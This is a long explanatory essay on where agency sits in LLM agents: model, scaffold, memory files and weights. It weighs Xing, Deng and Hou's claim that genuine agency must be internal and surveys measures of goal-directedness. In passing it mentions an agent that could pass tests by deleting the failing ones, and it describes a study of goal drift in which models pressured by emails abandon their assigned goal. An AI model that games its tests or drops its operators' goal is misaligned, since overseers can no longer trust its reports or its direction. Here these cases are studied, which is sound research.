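# Whether genuine agency must be built into an AI system or can be supplied by external scaffolding

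## What an LLM agent is made of

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. An LLM agent is a system in which such a model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. It may edit files, run programs, search the web or send messages, sometimes for hours without human input. Coding agents, which write and fix software, are the most familiar kind.

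People disagree about whether these systems should be called agents. Eric Xing, Mingkai Deng and Jinyu Hou argue in *Critique of Agent Model* (2026) that genuine agency requires a system to have its goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning within itself, and that software assembled around a model cannot supply them. Others hold that a model together with that software is already an agent. Judging between these views requires knowing what the parts of such a system are and where in it something like a goal is located.

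### The agent loop

On its own, a model only turns text into more text, so writing "I will now delete the file" does not delete the file. The model reads its context, the text available to it at that moment, and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), an early framework for describing LLM agents, represents this operation as X → X Y. Given a prompt X, the model defines a probability distribution P(Y | X) over possible continuations Y, and each call draws one of them. Engineers call the model stateless because nothing carries over from one call to the next.

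The scaffold, also called the harness, is the program that turns such text into deeds. OpenAI's engineer Michael Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, the company's coding agent:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. It contains general instructions, a list of tools with the arguments each one accepts, a description of what the agent may read and write, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder and, last, the user's request.
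2. The model produces output, which is either a message for the user or a request in a fixed format to use a tool, for example to run the command that lists the files in a folder.
3. If the output is a tool request, the scaffold reads it as an action and runs it.
4. The scaffold appends the request and its result to the prompt and calls the model again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model's output contains no tool request. That output goes to the user and the loop stops.

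Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a page of documentation for Claude Code, gives a small example. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model (Claude) first requests the test command, and the scaffold runs it and returns three failures. Next, the model requests the contents of the file and its tests. In the third round it requests an edit and a second test run, and all three tests pass. The fourth output is plain text reporting the fix, so the loop ends. The model could not have written the edit in the first round because the error messages were not yet in its context. Each action brings back information that the next prediction depends on.

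The scaffold also provides most of the agent's memory, and therefore most of the continuity a user sees over a long session. The model keeps nothing between calls, so Codex resends the entire history at every step, and the total data sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. When the history approaches the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, the scaffold replaces it with something shorter, typically a summary. This is called compaction, and it loses details. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that instructions from early in a conversation can get lost this way and advises users to put lasting rules in a file, which the scaffold supplies again.

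The amount of scaffolding a working agent needs varies widely. Martin Monperrus describes a coding agent whose only tool is the command line. It had no special commands for reading or editing files, so the model used the standard Unix ones. At the other end, *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper on general-purpose agents, finds that products such as Claude Code and Codex now share a more elaborate design. They have a main loop, a component that builds the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context), a common tool system, a way to hand subtasks to further model runs called sub-agents, and a compaction manager.

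### Model, scaffold and environment

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) represents the parts of an agent as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the harness, which includes prompting, memory, tool definitions, checks on results, retries and password handling. E is the environment, which supplies the state the system can observe, the actions it can take and their consequences. U is the user or institution that sets the objective and gives the system authority to act. For a coding agent, M usually runs on an AI company's servers and H on the developer's machine. E is the project's files, its tests and the operating system, and U is the developer.

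The separation matters because people confuse the parts. Zhu and Cai point out that when someone calls a new system "more agentic", the change may be a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer task or a more consequential environment, and none of these implies another. For example, how well a model reasons does not determine its authority to act, and even a weak model can hold broad credentials. Zhu and Cai add that much of what is called model performance is the performance of S as a whole, since changing the available commands or the feedback format can alter results while M stays the same.

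The boundaries between the parts are less sharp than the letters suggest, though. For example, a file of notes on the developer's disk looks like any other file in the environment while the model is editing it, but it functions as the system's memory when the scaffold loads it into the prompt the next morning.

### The places where a function can sit

An agent needs to check its work, remember rules and determine when to stop, and a designer can implement each of these functions in any of several places.

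| Place | What it holds in a coding agent | How long it lasts | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written code | The loop, spending limits, permission checks | Until someone edits the program or its settings | An engineer or user edits it |
| Prompt | The task, the system's standing instructions | One session, if compaction spares it | Someone types something else |
| Stored memory file | Project conventions, notes from earlier sessions | Across sessions | A person or the model rewrites the text |
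| The model's passing computation | The working-out of what to do next | One response, apart from what the scaffold saves | Only through the input or the weights |
| Weights | General skill at programming, habits of tone and refusal | Until further training | Engineers train the model again |

The weights are numbers set during training, and they determine how the model responds to any input. The model runs each input through these weights in a temporary computation, which includes any reasoning it writes out before it answers.

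There are at least five ways to get an LLM agent to follow a rule such as "run the tests before reporting a fix", and when all five work, an observer could not tell them apart. An engineer can write code that keeps the session from ending until the tests have run. The developer can type the rule into the prompt, or keep it in a project file that loads every time. If nobody has written the rule down, the model may still work out on the spot that an untested fix is risky. Or training may have made running tests so habitual that the model doesn't need to work it out.

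The coded check runs every time but covers only what its author foresaw, and the typed rule can be lost when the context is compacted. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, compares skill stored in the weights with text in the context. Skill in the weights is fast and carries over to many tasks without special infrastructure. But changing a single fact there requires retraining or delicate editing that may disturb something else, and auditing is hard because the relevant knowledge is spread over billions of numbers. Text in the context is easy to change, but it is short-lived, and models tend to miss material in the middle of a very long prompt. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) makes a similar comparison for procedures. Those in the weights are flexible but opaque, while symbolic structures outside the model can be inspected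 but someone has to build them. The paper predicts that future systems will combine the two.

Zhou and colleagues credit many of the largest recent gains in reliability to moving burdens out of the model. They compare this to using a shopping list, which leaves the shopper's memory unchanged but replaces a hard problem of recall with an easy one of recognition. Their position is nearly the opposite of what Xing, Deng and Hou recommend, though Zhou and colleagues are asking what makes a system reliable, while Xing, Deng and Hou are asking what makes it an agent.

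Even some of the passing computation in the table's fourth row outlives the response that produced it, in a form that the user cannot read. Codex saves the model's reasoning from one step as an encrypted block and sends it back with the next call. Bolin reports that Codex's newer form of compaction also produces an encrypted item, meant to preserve the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation.

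### A bug to fix overnight

Suppose a developer's web application logs some users out at random. Before going home, she tells a coding agent to find and fix the cause and not to stop until every test passes. The products described above already have the features needed for this task.

She sets up the job as what Anthropic's *Loop engineering* calls a goal-based loop. Each time the model tries to stop, a second model, the evaluator, checks whether her condition is met. If it isn't, the evaluator sends the first model back to work, unless the run has reached its maximum number of turns. She also caps spending and turns on a mode in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, so the agent doesn't have to wait for her approval.

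During the evening the model reads the login code, makes a guess, edits a file and runs the tests, two of which fail. By eleven the context is nearly full, and the scaffold compacts it. At two in the morning the model requests a command that would alter the live customer database. The classifier blocks it and the model receives the refusal as an ordinary tool result, then tries the command on a copy of the data instead. Around four the tests pass and the evaluator accepts the result. The agent has also saved a note that login sessions in this project expire by server time, not local time. The developer reads a summary at nine.

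The five things that Xing, Deng and Hou ask about sit in different places here:

- The goal is in the prompt she typed and in the stopping condition that the evaluator checks.
- The identity, so far as there is one, is in the system prompt, the project instructions and the saved notes, along with habits of conduct in the weights.
- The decision-making happens in the model's passing computation, which draws on the weights at every step.
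- Self-regulation is partly code (the caps, the permission checks, a setting for how much the model reasons) and partly the model's own output, which proposes when to stop.
- What the agent learned is in the notes file, and the weights are the same at nine as they were at six.

Small settings in the code can matter more than the model's judgement. Anthropic notes that in the four-round test repair described earlier, a limit of two turns would have ended the run before the model made the edit, however good its diagnosis was.

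### Workflows and agents

Engineers distinguish workflows from agents by how much the model controls. The distinction comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote in December 2024, when such systems were much weaker. In a workflow, code written in advance determines the order of the steps, and the model carries out each one. In an agent, the model directs its own process and tool use. Schluntz and Zhang described agents as "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

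A workflow for the logout bug might call the model to classify the report, call it again to propose a patch, run the tests, and call the model a last time to write the summary. It would follow that order for every bug, even when the first patch failed. The overnight agent has no fixed sequence of steps. Anthropic recommended workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and agents for tasks where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take. It warned that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. Anthropic calls both "agentic systems". Xing, Deng and Hou use "agentic" more narrowly, for systems whose competence lies in engineered workflows, and call systems with capabilities of their own "agentive".

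The line between workflows and agents has since blurred. In the overnight run, the model picks every step, but code requires an evaluation after each attempt to stop, so an agent is running inside a small workflow. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes LLM agents from other automatic software by when the course of action is created. Server-management software can run for years without supervision, but a developer fixed its rule for matching observations to actions before it started. An LLM agent creates its course of action only after someone states the goal. Foster grants that the model is itself a fixed mathematical function while it runs, but considers it new that no designer had to list the relevant behaviours or supply a model of the particular task.

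### The engineer's agent and the philosopher's

Even engineers use the word "agent" loosely. Bolin at one point uses it for the harness alone, the software that uses a model. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Sebastian Raschka uses it for the system that repeatedly calls the model inside an environment. In *Building effective agents*, his note on the Anthropic guide, the programmer Simon Willison complained that most people who use the term assume everyone else shares their definition. The ambiguity does little harm in building software, because the program runs the same whatever its parts are called.

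*(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) points out to software engineers that philosophers mean something else by "agent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry begins with a broad sense, in which anything that causes a change is an agent, and then turns to the narrower sense that philosophers have focused on, in which agency is the performance of intentional actions. In the tradition of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, to act intentionally is to act for a reason, which typically involves having a goal and a view of how to attain it. Suppose someone turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar by doing so. Alerting the burglar still counts as an action because the person meant to do the same thing under another description, turning on the light. The standard theory also requires that the person's own desires, beliefs or intentions cause the movement in the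 right way.

Now suppose that the overnight edit stops the random logouts but also breaks a monthly report. An engineer can trace each effect to a line of code, but a philosopher would ask whether the system meant to make the edit under some description. On the standard theory, that requires something in the system to play the role of a desire to stop the logouts, something else to play the role of a belief that this edit would stop them, and the two together to cause the edit. The prompt states the aim, but the developer wrote it, and much of the dispute is about whether an aim supplied this way can become the system's own. Failing to meet the standard theory would not settle whether the system is an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the objection that the theory requires too much, since some simple organisms seem to be genuine agents without having beliefs or desires.

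## The argument that agency must be built into the system

In the overnight repair, the developer set the goal of stopping the random logouts, and the scaffold kept supplying it to the model until morning. In *Critique of Agent Model*, Eric Xing, Mingkai Deng and Jinyu Hou argue that a genuine agent must have its goals, and the other four things they ask about, within itself. The repair was therefore automation by their standard, however well it went.

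Xing is president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). Deng and Hou work with him at MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models and at Carnegie Mellon University. When they published the paper in June 2026, companies were selling LLM systems as "coding agents" and "AI co-scientists", while others warned that a "machine agency" might escape human control. Xing, Deng and Hou think that engineers need to know where automation ends and agency begins in order to build capable systems, and that everyone else needs to know it in order to judge what there is to fear.

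### Descartes and *Dune*

Xing, Deng and Hou take from Descartes the idea that agency rests on independent thought. His remarks about machines in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) suit their argument. He allowed that a machine might do many things as well as a person, or better, but he expected it to fail at others because each thing it did would need its own arrangement of parts. He thought reason, by contrast, was an instrument that works in every kind of situation. A workflow that puts every bug through the same fixed steps is a machine of the kind Descartes described, but it is harder to say that of a model that works out a new plan for each bug.

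Invoking Descartes also brings in his view of the mind as autonomous and turned inward to inspect its own contents. Open Book Publishers' chapter *Agency* contrasts this view with that of Aristotle, C. S. Peirce and John Dewey, whose agent resembles a pastry chef who imagines a cake, assembles the ingredients and bakes it. Someone who holds the second view has less reason to care whether the recipe is in the chef's head or on a card. ScienceToStartup (2026), a site that summarises research, even describes a framework that uses "Cartesian agency" to mean an LLM coupled to an engineered runtime, the design that Xing, Deng and Hou find inadequate. According to that framework, separating the model from the runtime makes a system modular and easier to govern but can cause bottlenecks.

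The other inspiration is the autonomous beings of science fiction. Xing has drawn on the genre before. *For Eric Xing, Purpose Should Drive Intelligence* (Currin, 2025) reports that he took his model of a goal-oriented agent from Frank Herbert's *Dune* in a lecture at Columbia University. The Kwisatz Haderach in that series inherits the experiences of all its ancestors and can simulate the outcome of every possible scenario. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) started from the same novel.

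Fiction can depict the kind of agency sought, but it can't show what a machine must be made of to have it. The Kwisatz Haderach is also an awkward model for a theory that values what comes from within. In the Dune novels, a secretive order spends generations breeding him for its own purposes, yet readers don't usually conclude that he lacks agency.

### Agentic and agentive systems

In the definitions Downes (2026) quotes from the paper, agentic systems complete tasks through "externally orchestrated tools and workflows", while the capabilities of agentive systems "arise from internal organization". The paper's own summary contrasts external scaffolding with internal initiative. The paper concludes that agentic systems suit prescribed tasks, and that only agentive systems can operate with what it calls true autonomy in the open world, where nobody has listed the tasks beforehand. It includes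 social interaction among the capabilities that should arise from within.

"Agentive" seems to be a recent addition to Xing's vocabulary. In *Critiques of World Models*, the name of his broader research programme, PAN, stood for "Physical, Agentic, and Nested". By May 2026, the middle word had become "agentive" in a talk abstract for the Embedded Vision Summit. The abstract also promises a "true agent model, rather than an LLM wrapper or software pipeline", one that does more than react to outside stimuli.

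Other writers use similar words for different things. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) reserves "agentic" for systems that can represent, evaluate and revise their own goals, which is close to what Xing, Deng and Hou mean by "agentive". *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework* (2025) has a stricter category, "agential", for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which arguably only living organisms do so far. An AI system could internalise all five of Xing, Deng and Hou's structures and still not be agential, because it would depend on people for its chips and electricity.

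The Goal-Identity-Configurator (GIC) is a proposed architecture for getting from agentic to agentive systems, and it has five parts. The system breaks its goals into a hierarchy of smaller ones. It has an identity that evolves. It chooses actions by simulative reasoning, which means using a world model to predict the consequences of several candidates. The world model is a separately trained component that predicts the next state of the environment. A learned configurator decides whether, when and how deeply to plan. The system also directs its own learning, from real experience and from episodes it simulates. In a passage that Downes quotes, this learning includes changing its own parameters in response to what happens after deployment, something the overnight agent could not do.

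### The argument in steps

A reconstruction of the argument, in wording that is not the authors' own, might run as follows:

1. A genuine agent has goals, an identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. (Conceptual)
2. Each of these counts towards a system's agency only if the system has internalised it. (Conceptual)
3. In current LLM agents, external scaffolding supplies much of this structure. (Empirical)
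4. Therefore current LLM agents are not genuine agents. (From 1, 2 and 3)
5. Scaffolding equips a system only for the kinds of task its engineers foresaw, and the open world presents others. (Empirical)
6. A system that has internalised all five structures can handle tasks that nobody foresaw. (Empirical)
7. Therefore agentive systems, and only they, can act in the open world with true autonomy. (From 5 and 6)

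No experiment can settle premises 1 and 2, because they concern what should count as an agent. People test such claims by applying them to cases such as animals, infants and companies, and judging whether the results are acceptable. Foster rejects premise 2 outright and treats agency as a property of whole systems. He argues that a model that maps prompts to responses is not an agent, but becomes part of one when engineers embed it in a persistent loop that accumulates state, acts without waiting for each request, pursues a goal and deals with an open environment. He doesn't think it matters that someone wrote the code for the loop.

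Premise 3 is only partly true of the overnight agent, whose decision-making took place in the model's own computation.

Premise 5 fits workflows much better than it fits loops in which the model, as Foster stresses, works out its course of action only once it has a goal. He grants that the available actions, interfaces, permissions and computing budget still limit what such a system can do, but those limits would apply to a GIC system too. Zhou and colleagues also challenge the premise, observing that models without outside structure often work out a long procedure afresh each time instead of executing it consistently. Their example is a coding agent that has to add a feature to a large repository, where stored project memory and written conventions serve the same purpose as the shopping list. If they are right, scaffolding can help with the long, messy jobs that premise 5 reserves for agentive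 systems.

The evidence for premise 6 covers only parts of the design. The Embedded Vision Summit abstract reports strong results for PAN in simulating the effects of actions and in long-range forecasting. Other work by the same group, described below, tests a learned configurator together with a planner. Neither tests a system that has its own goals and an evolving identity and keeps learning in the open world.

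The conclusion in step 7 also has a weakness, because "true autonomy" is ambiguous. If it means acting without outside structure, step 7 is true by definition and doesn't need premises 5 and 6. If it means succeeding at unforeseen tasks, step 7 is a prediction, which a heavily scaffolded system could disprove by succeeding at such tasks.

### Three readings of "internalised"

Premises 2 and 3 both depend on the word "internalised", which can mean at least three things:

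- **Location:** the structure is in the model's weights or in the system's own modules, not in the software around them.
- **Origin:** the system learned the structure, and engineers did not write it by hand.
- **Control:** the system itself can revise the structure.

*Critique of Agent Model* gives some support to each reading. It proposes putting the five structures "within the system itself", which suggests location. It says that agentive capabilities "arise endogenously", which suggests origin. Its summary ends by calling for "models that can harness themselves", which is about control. In people these properties often go together, since a learned skill is in the person's brain and she can usually refine it, but the overnight agent has some of them without the others.

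| Part of the overnight agent | Location: inside the model? | Origin: learned? | Control: can the system revise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note that sessions expire by server time | No, it is a file on disk | Yes, from the night's work | Yes, by rewriting the file |
| Habit of running the tests | Yes, in the weights | Yes, in training | No, the weights stay fixed |
| Spending cap | No, it is a setting | No, the developer chose it | No |
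| Aim of stopping the logouts | No, it is in the prompt | No, she typed it | No, though the model interprets it |

The note is an especially difficult case for premise 2. The agent discovered on its own that login sessions expired by server time, chose to record this, and can correct the record tomorrow. The note therefore came from the agent and is under its control, and only its location is external. The agent lacks this control over its testing habit, which is in the weights and can't be altered by anything the agent does overnight.

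Whether agency is located inside the system depends on where the system ends, which philosophers of the extended mind have long debated. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, defines an agent's configuration as its weights and scaffold together, because both determine what it does. The definition excludes only the temporary working state, which the system discards when a task ends. By this definition, the notes file is as much a part of the agent as the weights are.

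Where a habit is stored still affects how reliably it guides an agent's actions. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that a stored item cannot constrain the next action unless it is in the model's context. If an agent's identity includes a concern for privacy, for example, words about privacy have to be in the context when it acts. Likewise, a note about server time has no effect when the scaffold fails to load it. The weights take part in every response, so a habit stored in them is more dependable than one stored in a file. Loading files more reliably would shrink this difference.

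#### From scaffold to weights

Some of the same researchers have moved a structure from scaffolding into weights. In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that decides for itself when to plan. They first built a scaffold in which one prompted LLM, the configurator, could call on others to plan, interpret the user's intent or summarise progress. They recorded the system's runs, kept those that reached correct answers and involved enough reasoning, and trained a much smaller model on 4,845 examples. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model as it practised tasks. This single model then did the configuring and planning within its own written reasoning.

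The structure moved from outside the model to inside it. Its origin is mixed. The small model learned the pattern, but engineers had designed and prompted it, and part of the reward was for keeping to the required format. Deng and colleagues say a system could learn the three-way division of labour from scratch and that they used the examples to speed up learning. As for control, the model decides at each turn whether to plan, but it cannot change how it makes that decision without more training.

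Suppose that the prompted system and the trained one behaved identically. If location is what matters, training turned a non-agent into something closer to an agent without changing its behavior. Someone who finds that odd has reason to think that origin or control matters instead.

GIC is hard to reconcile with a purely spatial reading of "internal". Its world model is a separately trained component, so "internal" can't mean inside a single network. The overnight run also used a separately trained component, the evaluator that checked whether the developer's condition was met. Location alone doesn't justify counting the world model as part of the system and the evaluator as part of the scaffold. Origin doesn't either, because both components are learned and engineers chose to include each one in its design.

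#### Control as authority

Control is easier to make precise. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, write a system's choice of action, leaving out delays, as

u(t) = π_α(t)( I(t); θ(t), ζ(t) ).

Here u is the action at time t, and I is the information available, including memory and tool results. The rule π that turns information into action depends on its adjustable parameters θ, the goal ζ, and α, which selects one strategy from several. Another variable, c, describes the system's workflow, or how its parts connect. In this framework, agency is the system's authority to change θ, α, c or ζ while it runs, so a controller that runs unsupervised for years under a fixed rule is autonomous but has no agency.

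Eslami and Yu arrange this authority in five cumulative levels. At level 1 everything is fixed. Level 2 adds memory and adaptation, level 3 adds a choice among tools and strategies, level 4 adds the authority to change the workflow, and level 5 adds the authority to change the goal. The overnight agent chose its tools and largely arranged its own steps, which puts it at about level 3 or 4, but it had no authority over the goal. The framework doesn't specify where any of these variables is stored, so a system could reach level 5 by rewriting a goal kept in a text file. Even at level 5, the goals and designs must come from an admissible set, and Eslami and Yu treat such limits as fixed before the system starts.

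*Governance by Design* (2026) suggests tests for whether an agent has internalised a norm. The agent should resist prompts that contradict the norm and behave consistently in situations unlike any in its training. The spending cap would pass the first test better than any trained habit, since no prompt can raise a number fixed in the settings. Yet the cap is external on all three readings. Resistance to prompts therefore doesn't show that a norm is internal unless the test also examines what produces the resistance.

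#### The premises under each reading

Which premises are plausible depends on what "internalised" means. Premise 2, that only internalised structure counts towards agency, is most plausible if the word means under the system's control, because an aim that a system can't question or drop does seem to be somebody else's. But then whether premise 3 holds depends on the product and even on its permission settings, and much of the overnight scaffold would count as internal because the model could edit it. Premise 5, that scaffolding fails outside the tasks its engineers foresaw, is most plausible if the word refers to origin, because hand-written rules cover only what their writers thought of. However, a notes file that an agent fills in as it works is not a hand-written rule, so this version of the premise doesn't cover one of the main kinds of scaffolding. Defining "internalised" by location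 best fits the authors' objection to scaffolding, but location has the least to do with agency or with the range of tasks a system can handle. For the argument to work, all its premises must hold on the same reading, and they don't clearly do so on any of the three.

### Necessary for agency, or useful in the open world?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Xing described a recent hike in the Austrian Alps, according to MBZUAI's *Eric Xing explores the 'next phase of intelligence' at Davos* (2026). He had consulted chatbots and travel guides and was carrying a Google map, but the snow got too deep, the path disappeared, and he had to rely on himself. Xing used the story to illustrate what he calls physical intelligence, but it also supports premise 5, since the map covered only what its makers had foreseen.

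The story is a weaker case for premise 2. Xing was already an agent on the lower slopes, where he could see the path and had a map. He was going somewhere for his own reasons, and external guidance didn't make the walk any less his action. When the path vanished, he had no help and needed competence. The story shows that inner resources are useful when outside structure runs out, but not that a system has no agency while it relies on that structure.

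The whole argument has the same gap. Premises 5 and 6 are about what a system can do, and no amount of evidence about performance will establish premise 2, which is about what a system is. Someone could accept that internalised systems cope better with surprises and still agree with Foster that a model in a persistent loop is a more limited kind of agent.

A stronger argument for necessity would show that any sufficiently capable system must have the structure in question. Such a result exists for one of the five dimensions. *General agents need world models* proves that any agent whose performance stays within a set distance of the best possible, across a wide enough range of goals, has a world model encoded in its policy, the rule by which it selects actions. The better the agent performs or the more complex its goals, the more accurate that model has to be. This supports Xing, Deng and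 Hou's case by tying prediction to general competence. But the proof holds for any architecture and training, so the world model need not be a separate module like the one in GIC. If the policy belongs to a model and scaffold together, the theorem also doesn't show which of them contains the world model. Xing, Deng and Hou give no comparable proof for identity or self-directed learning.

Results on scaffolding also show why "built in" and "internalised" should be distinguished. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Akata (2026) varied the configuration of a coding agent on four scientific tasks. Prompting the agent to verify its answer had little effect on whether it did so, but giving it a dedicated verification tool changed its behaviour substantially. Xing, Deng and Hou could take this as support for building self-regulation into the system's structure rather than relying on instructions,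 although the structure that worked here was an external tool.

### All five, or agency by degrees?

Simple organisms are a problem for Premise 1, which requires all five structures. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) agrees with Xing, Deng and Hou that what is inside the system matters. It ties agency to persistent internal state that the environment does not fully specify, and it suggests that establishing such agency in machines may require learning through interaction with the physical world. Yet it counts bacteria and the Venus flytrap as having this kind of agency, although neither has an evolving identity in any rich sense or simulates the consequences of several plans. In *Agency*, Elisabeth Pacherie (2026) attributes some of the difficulty to method, because philosophers who start from human intentional action struggle to give a positive account of anything more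 elementary. Premise 1's list of five capacities, modelled on people and fictional heroes, has the same drawback.

Human cases raise doubts too. A person whose amnesia prevents her from forming lasting memories still makes tea because she wants some. She has lost much of her capacity to learn, and perhaps part of her identity, but it would be strange to say that she has stopped acting.

The obvious fix is to treat agency as a matter of degree. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes grades of autonomy, from self-regulation up to human self-governance. Single-celled organisms regulate themselves but are not "authentic", because their reactions to light seem to depend entirely on the dispositions of their kind and not on what they have learned as individuals. The overnight agent's weights are the dispositions of its kind, since every session of the same model shares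 them. What it has learned as an individual is in the notes file, so by this measure the external file brings it closer to authenticity than the weights do.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) breaks agency into fewer parts, requiring a system to generate actions, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that representation changes. A thermostat generates actions but has no model of their outcomes, so it has one component of agency but is not a full agent. Xing, Deng and Hou could adopt a similar graded view and claim that a system has more agency the more of the five structures it internalises. That would be easier to defend than their original claim, but agentic and agentive systems would become two ends of a scale instead of separate categories, and step 4 would no longer follow. Current LLM agents would have some agency, unevenly spread.

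A more demanding view would keep the boundary but move it, perhaps by requiring that real agents start tasks themselves. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) observes that most LLM agents remain organised around an initiating event, such as a prompt, a schedule or a tool result. But *The word agent is ambiguous* describes LLMs with a "heartbeat", a piece of scaffolding that lets them run without direct human input, alongside a file describing who they are and a store of memories. Such a system can begin a task that nobody requested. Its initiative comes partly from the scaffold, which triggers the run, and partly from the model, which chooses what to do.

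At Davos, Xing said that present LLMs have a kind of book knowledge, with physical and then social intelligence still to come. Further off is what he calls philosophical intelligence, in which models are curious, look for data and explain things without being asked. At that stage "you start to see signs of identity and agency", he said, adding that "we are very far from there". MBZUAI published the remark five months before *Critique of Agent Model* proposed a design for getting there. In Xing's forecast, agency arrives late and its parts arrive more or less together. The overnight agent suggests that they arrive more separately. It made its own decisions, kept notes it could rewrite, and shared the job of regulating itself with the scaffold, but it had no say over the goal.

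## Goals and where they come from

The developer told the overnight agent to fix the random logouts and keep going until every test passed, but the model worked out nearly all the steps itself. So it helps to see how much of an agent's goal the prompt contains before asking whether the goal is the agent's own.

### From a prompt to a command

To carry out "stop the random logouts", the model has to break it into smaller aims, such as finding where sessions end early, and then turn each aim into commands that open a file or run a test. *Agentic Software* (2026) divides an agent system into a model, tools, memory and a planning mechanism that breaks the user's intent into sequences of actions. In the overnight run, the planning mechanism was just the model's own reasoning. When the classifier blocked the command on the live database, the model kept the same subgoal but used a different method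 to pursue it.

The prompt also left a lot out. Nothing the developer typed ruled out making every test pass by deleting the ones that fail. If the agent leaves the tests alone, it does so because training has taught it what people usually mean by such a request. Foster's working definition of an agent allows the goal specification to be partial and to evolve. In today's agents, the goal is mostly a piece of text, and Foster points out that operating systems keep track of running programs and their permissions but have no object that represents a goal.

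*Critique of Agent Model* proposes the GIC architecture, which includes hierarchical goal decomposition. The overnight agent already does something similar, but one difference could be durability. Its subgoals were text in its context, so compaction could have dropped one, whereas a system that held the hierarchy as a lasting structure of its own would not have that problem. Even in such a system, the top-level goal could still be a sentence that somebody typed. The agent Addison proposes in *La VIDA* sets itself new top-level goals when events invalidate the old ones. It chooses goals that are broadly useful, suit its existing skills and fit social norms, although people would still have designed those criteria.

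### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in crediting a system with goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), calculates how much better the goal predicts a system's choices than chance does:

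MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses, and U scores how well the outcome serves the goal. D is each decision, Pa_D is what the system can observe when it makes that decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. Π_U is a set of model policies, with one or sometimes several for each attainable level of success. Each is as random as possible while still reaching its level. The formula uses the model policy that best predicts the real system, so a clumsy agent can still count as somewhat goal-directed.

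Suppose an agent chooses between two commands, only one of which serves the goal, and picks that one 90% of the time. The best-fitting model policy also picks it 90% of the time. With logarithms to base 2, the average log-probability of that policy's predictions is 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 = −0.47, compared with −1 for a coin toss, so the agent scores 0.53 bits over chance. An agent that picks the useful command 50% of the time scores 0, and one that always picks it scores 1 bit, the maximum for two options. An agent that picks it only 10% of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because avoiding the command that consistently isn't due to chance either.

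The result depends heavily on what the observer chooses to measure. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score if its "goal" is defined as doing what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that we would learn little from scoring a language model on the text it outputs. For systems that take instructions, they recommend including the instruction among the variables. Without it, an agent that fixes logouts on Monday and writes invoices on Tuesday looks aimless.

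MEG doesn't depend on who set the goal or where the system stores it. If the scaffold's evaluator keeps sending the model back to the task, and the tests pass more often as a result, the combined system becomes more goal-directed by this measure. This fits Foster's view of agency better than Xing, Deng and Hou's.

A low score could also reflect a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate skill from effort with a ratio:

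GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

One study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on stacking blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower using a measuring tool that gave noisy readings. The study first tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it always measured that well. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulation predicts 18 cm and the model builds one of 17 cm, its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gained 2 cm of the predicted 3 cm over a random tower.

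Most models fell short of 1. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" raised performance somewhat, though not to the level its abilities allowed.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model. If so, a model gets its goal from the prompt but its diligence in pursuing that goal from training. The evidence is limited to one toy environment and to early-2025 models without scaffolds. A model that seemed lazy may also have been pursuing another goal it learned in training, such as keeping its answers short.

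*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) varies the agent's tasks and also uses probes, simple classifiers that try to read goal-relevant information from the model's internal activations before and after it reasons. In the behavioural tests, the agent handled instrumental goals well, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected what it did.

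### Goal drift

An agent that works all night also has to keep its goal. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this by making four models portfolio managers at a fictional firm. The system prompt set a goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Emails and news articles then pressured the models to pursue the opposite goal, without ever directly ordering a change. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget invested in stocks that serve the original goal, compared with a run without pressure. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

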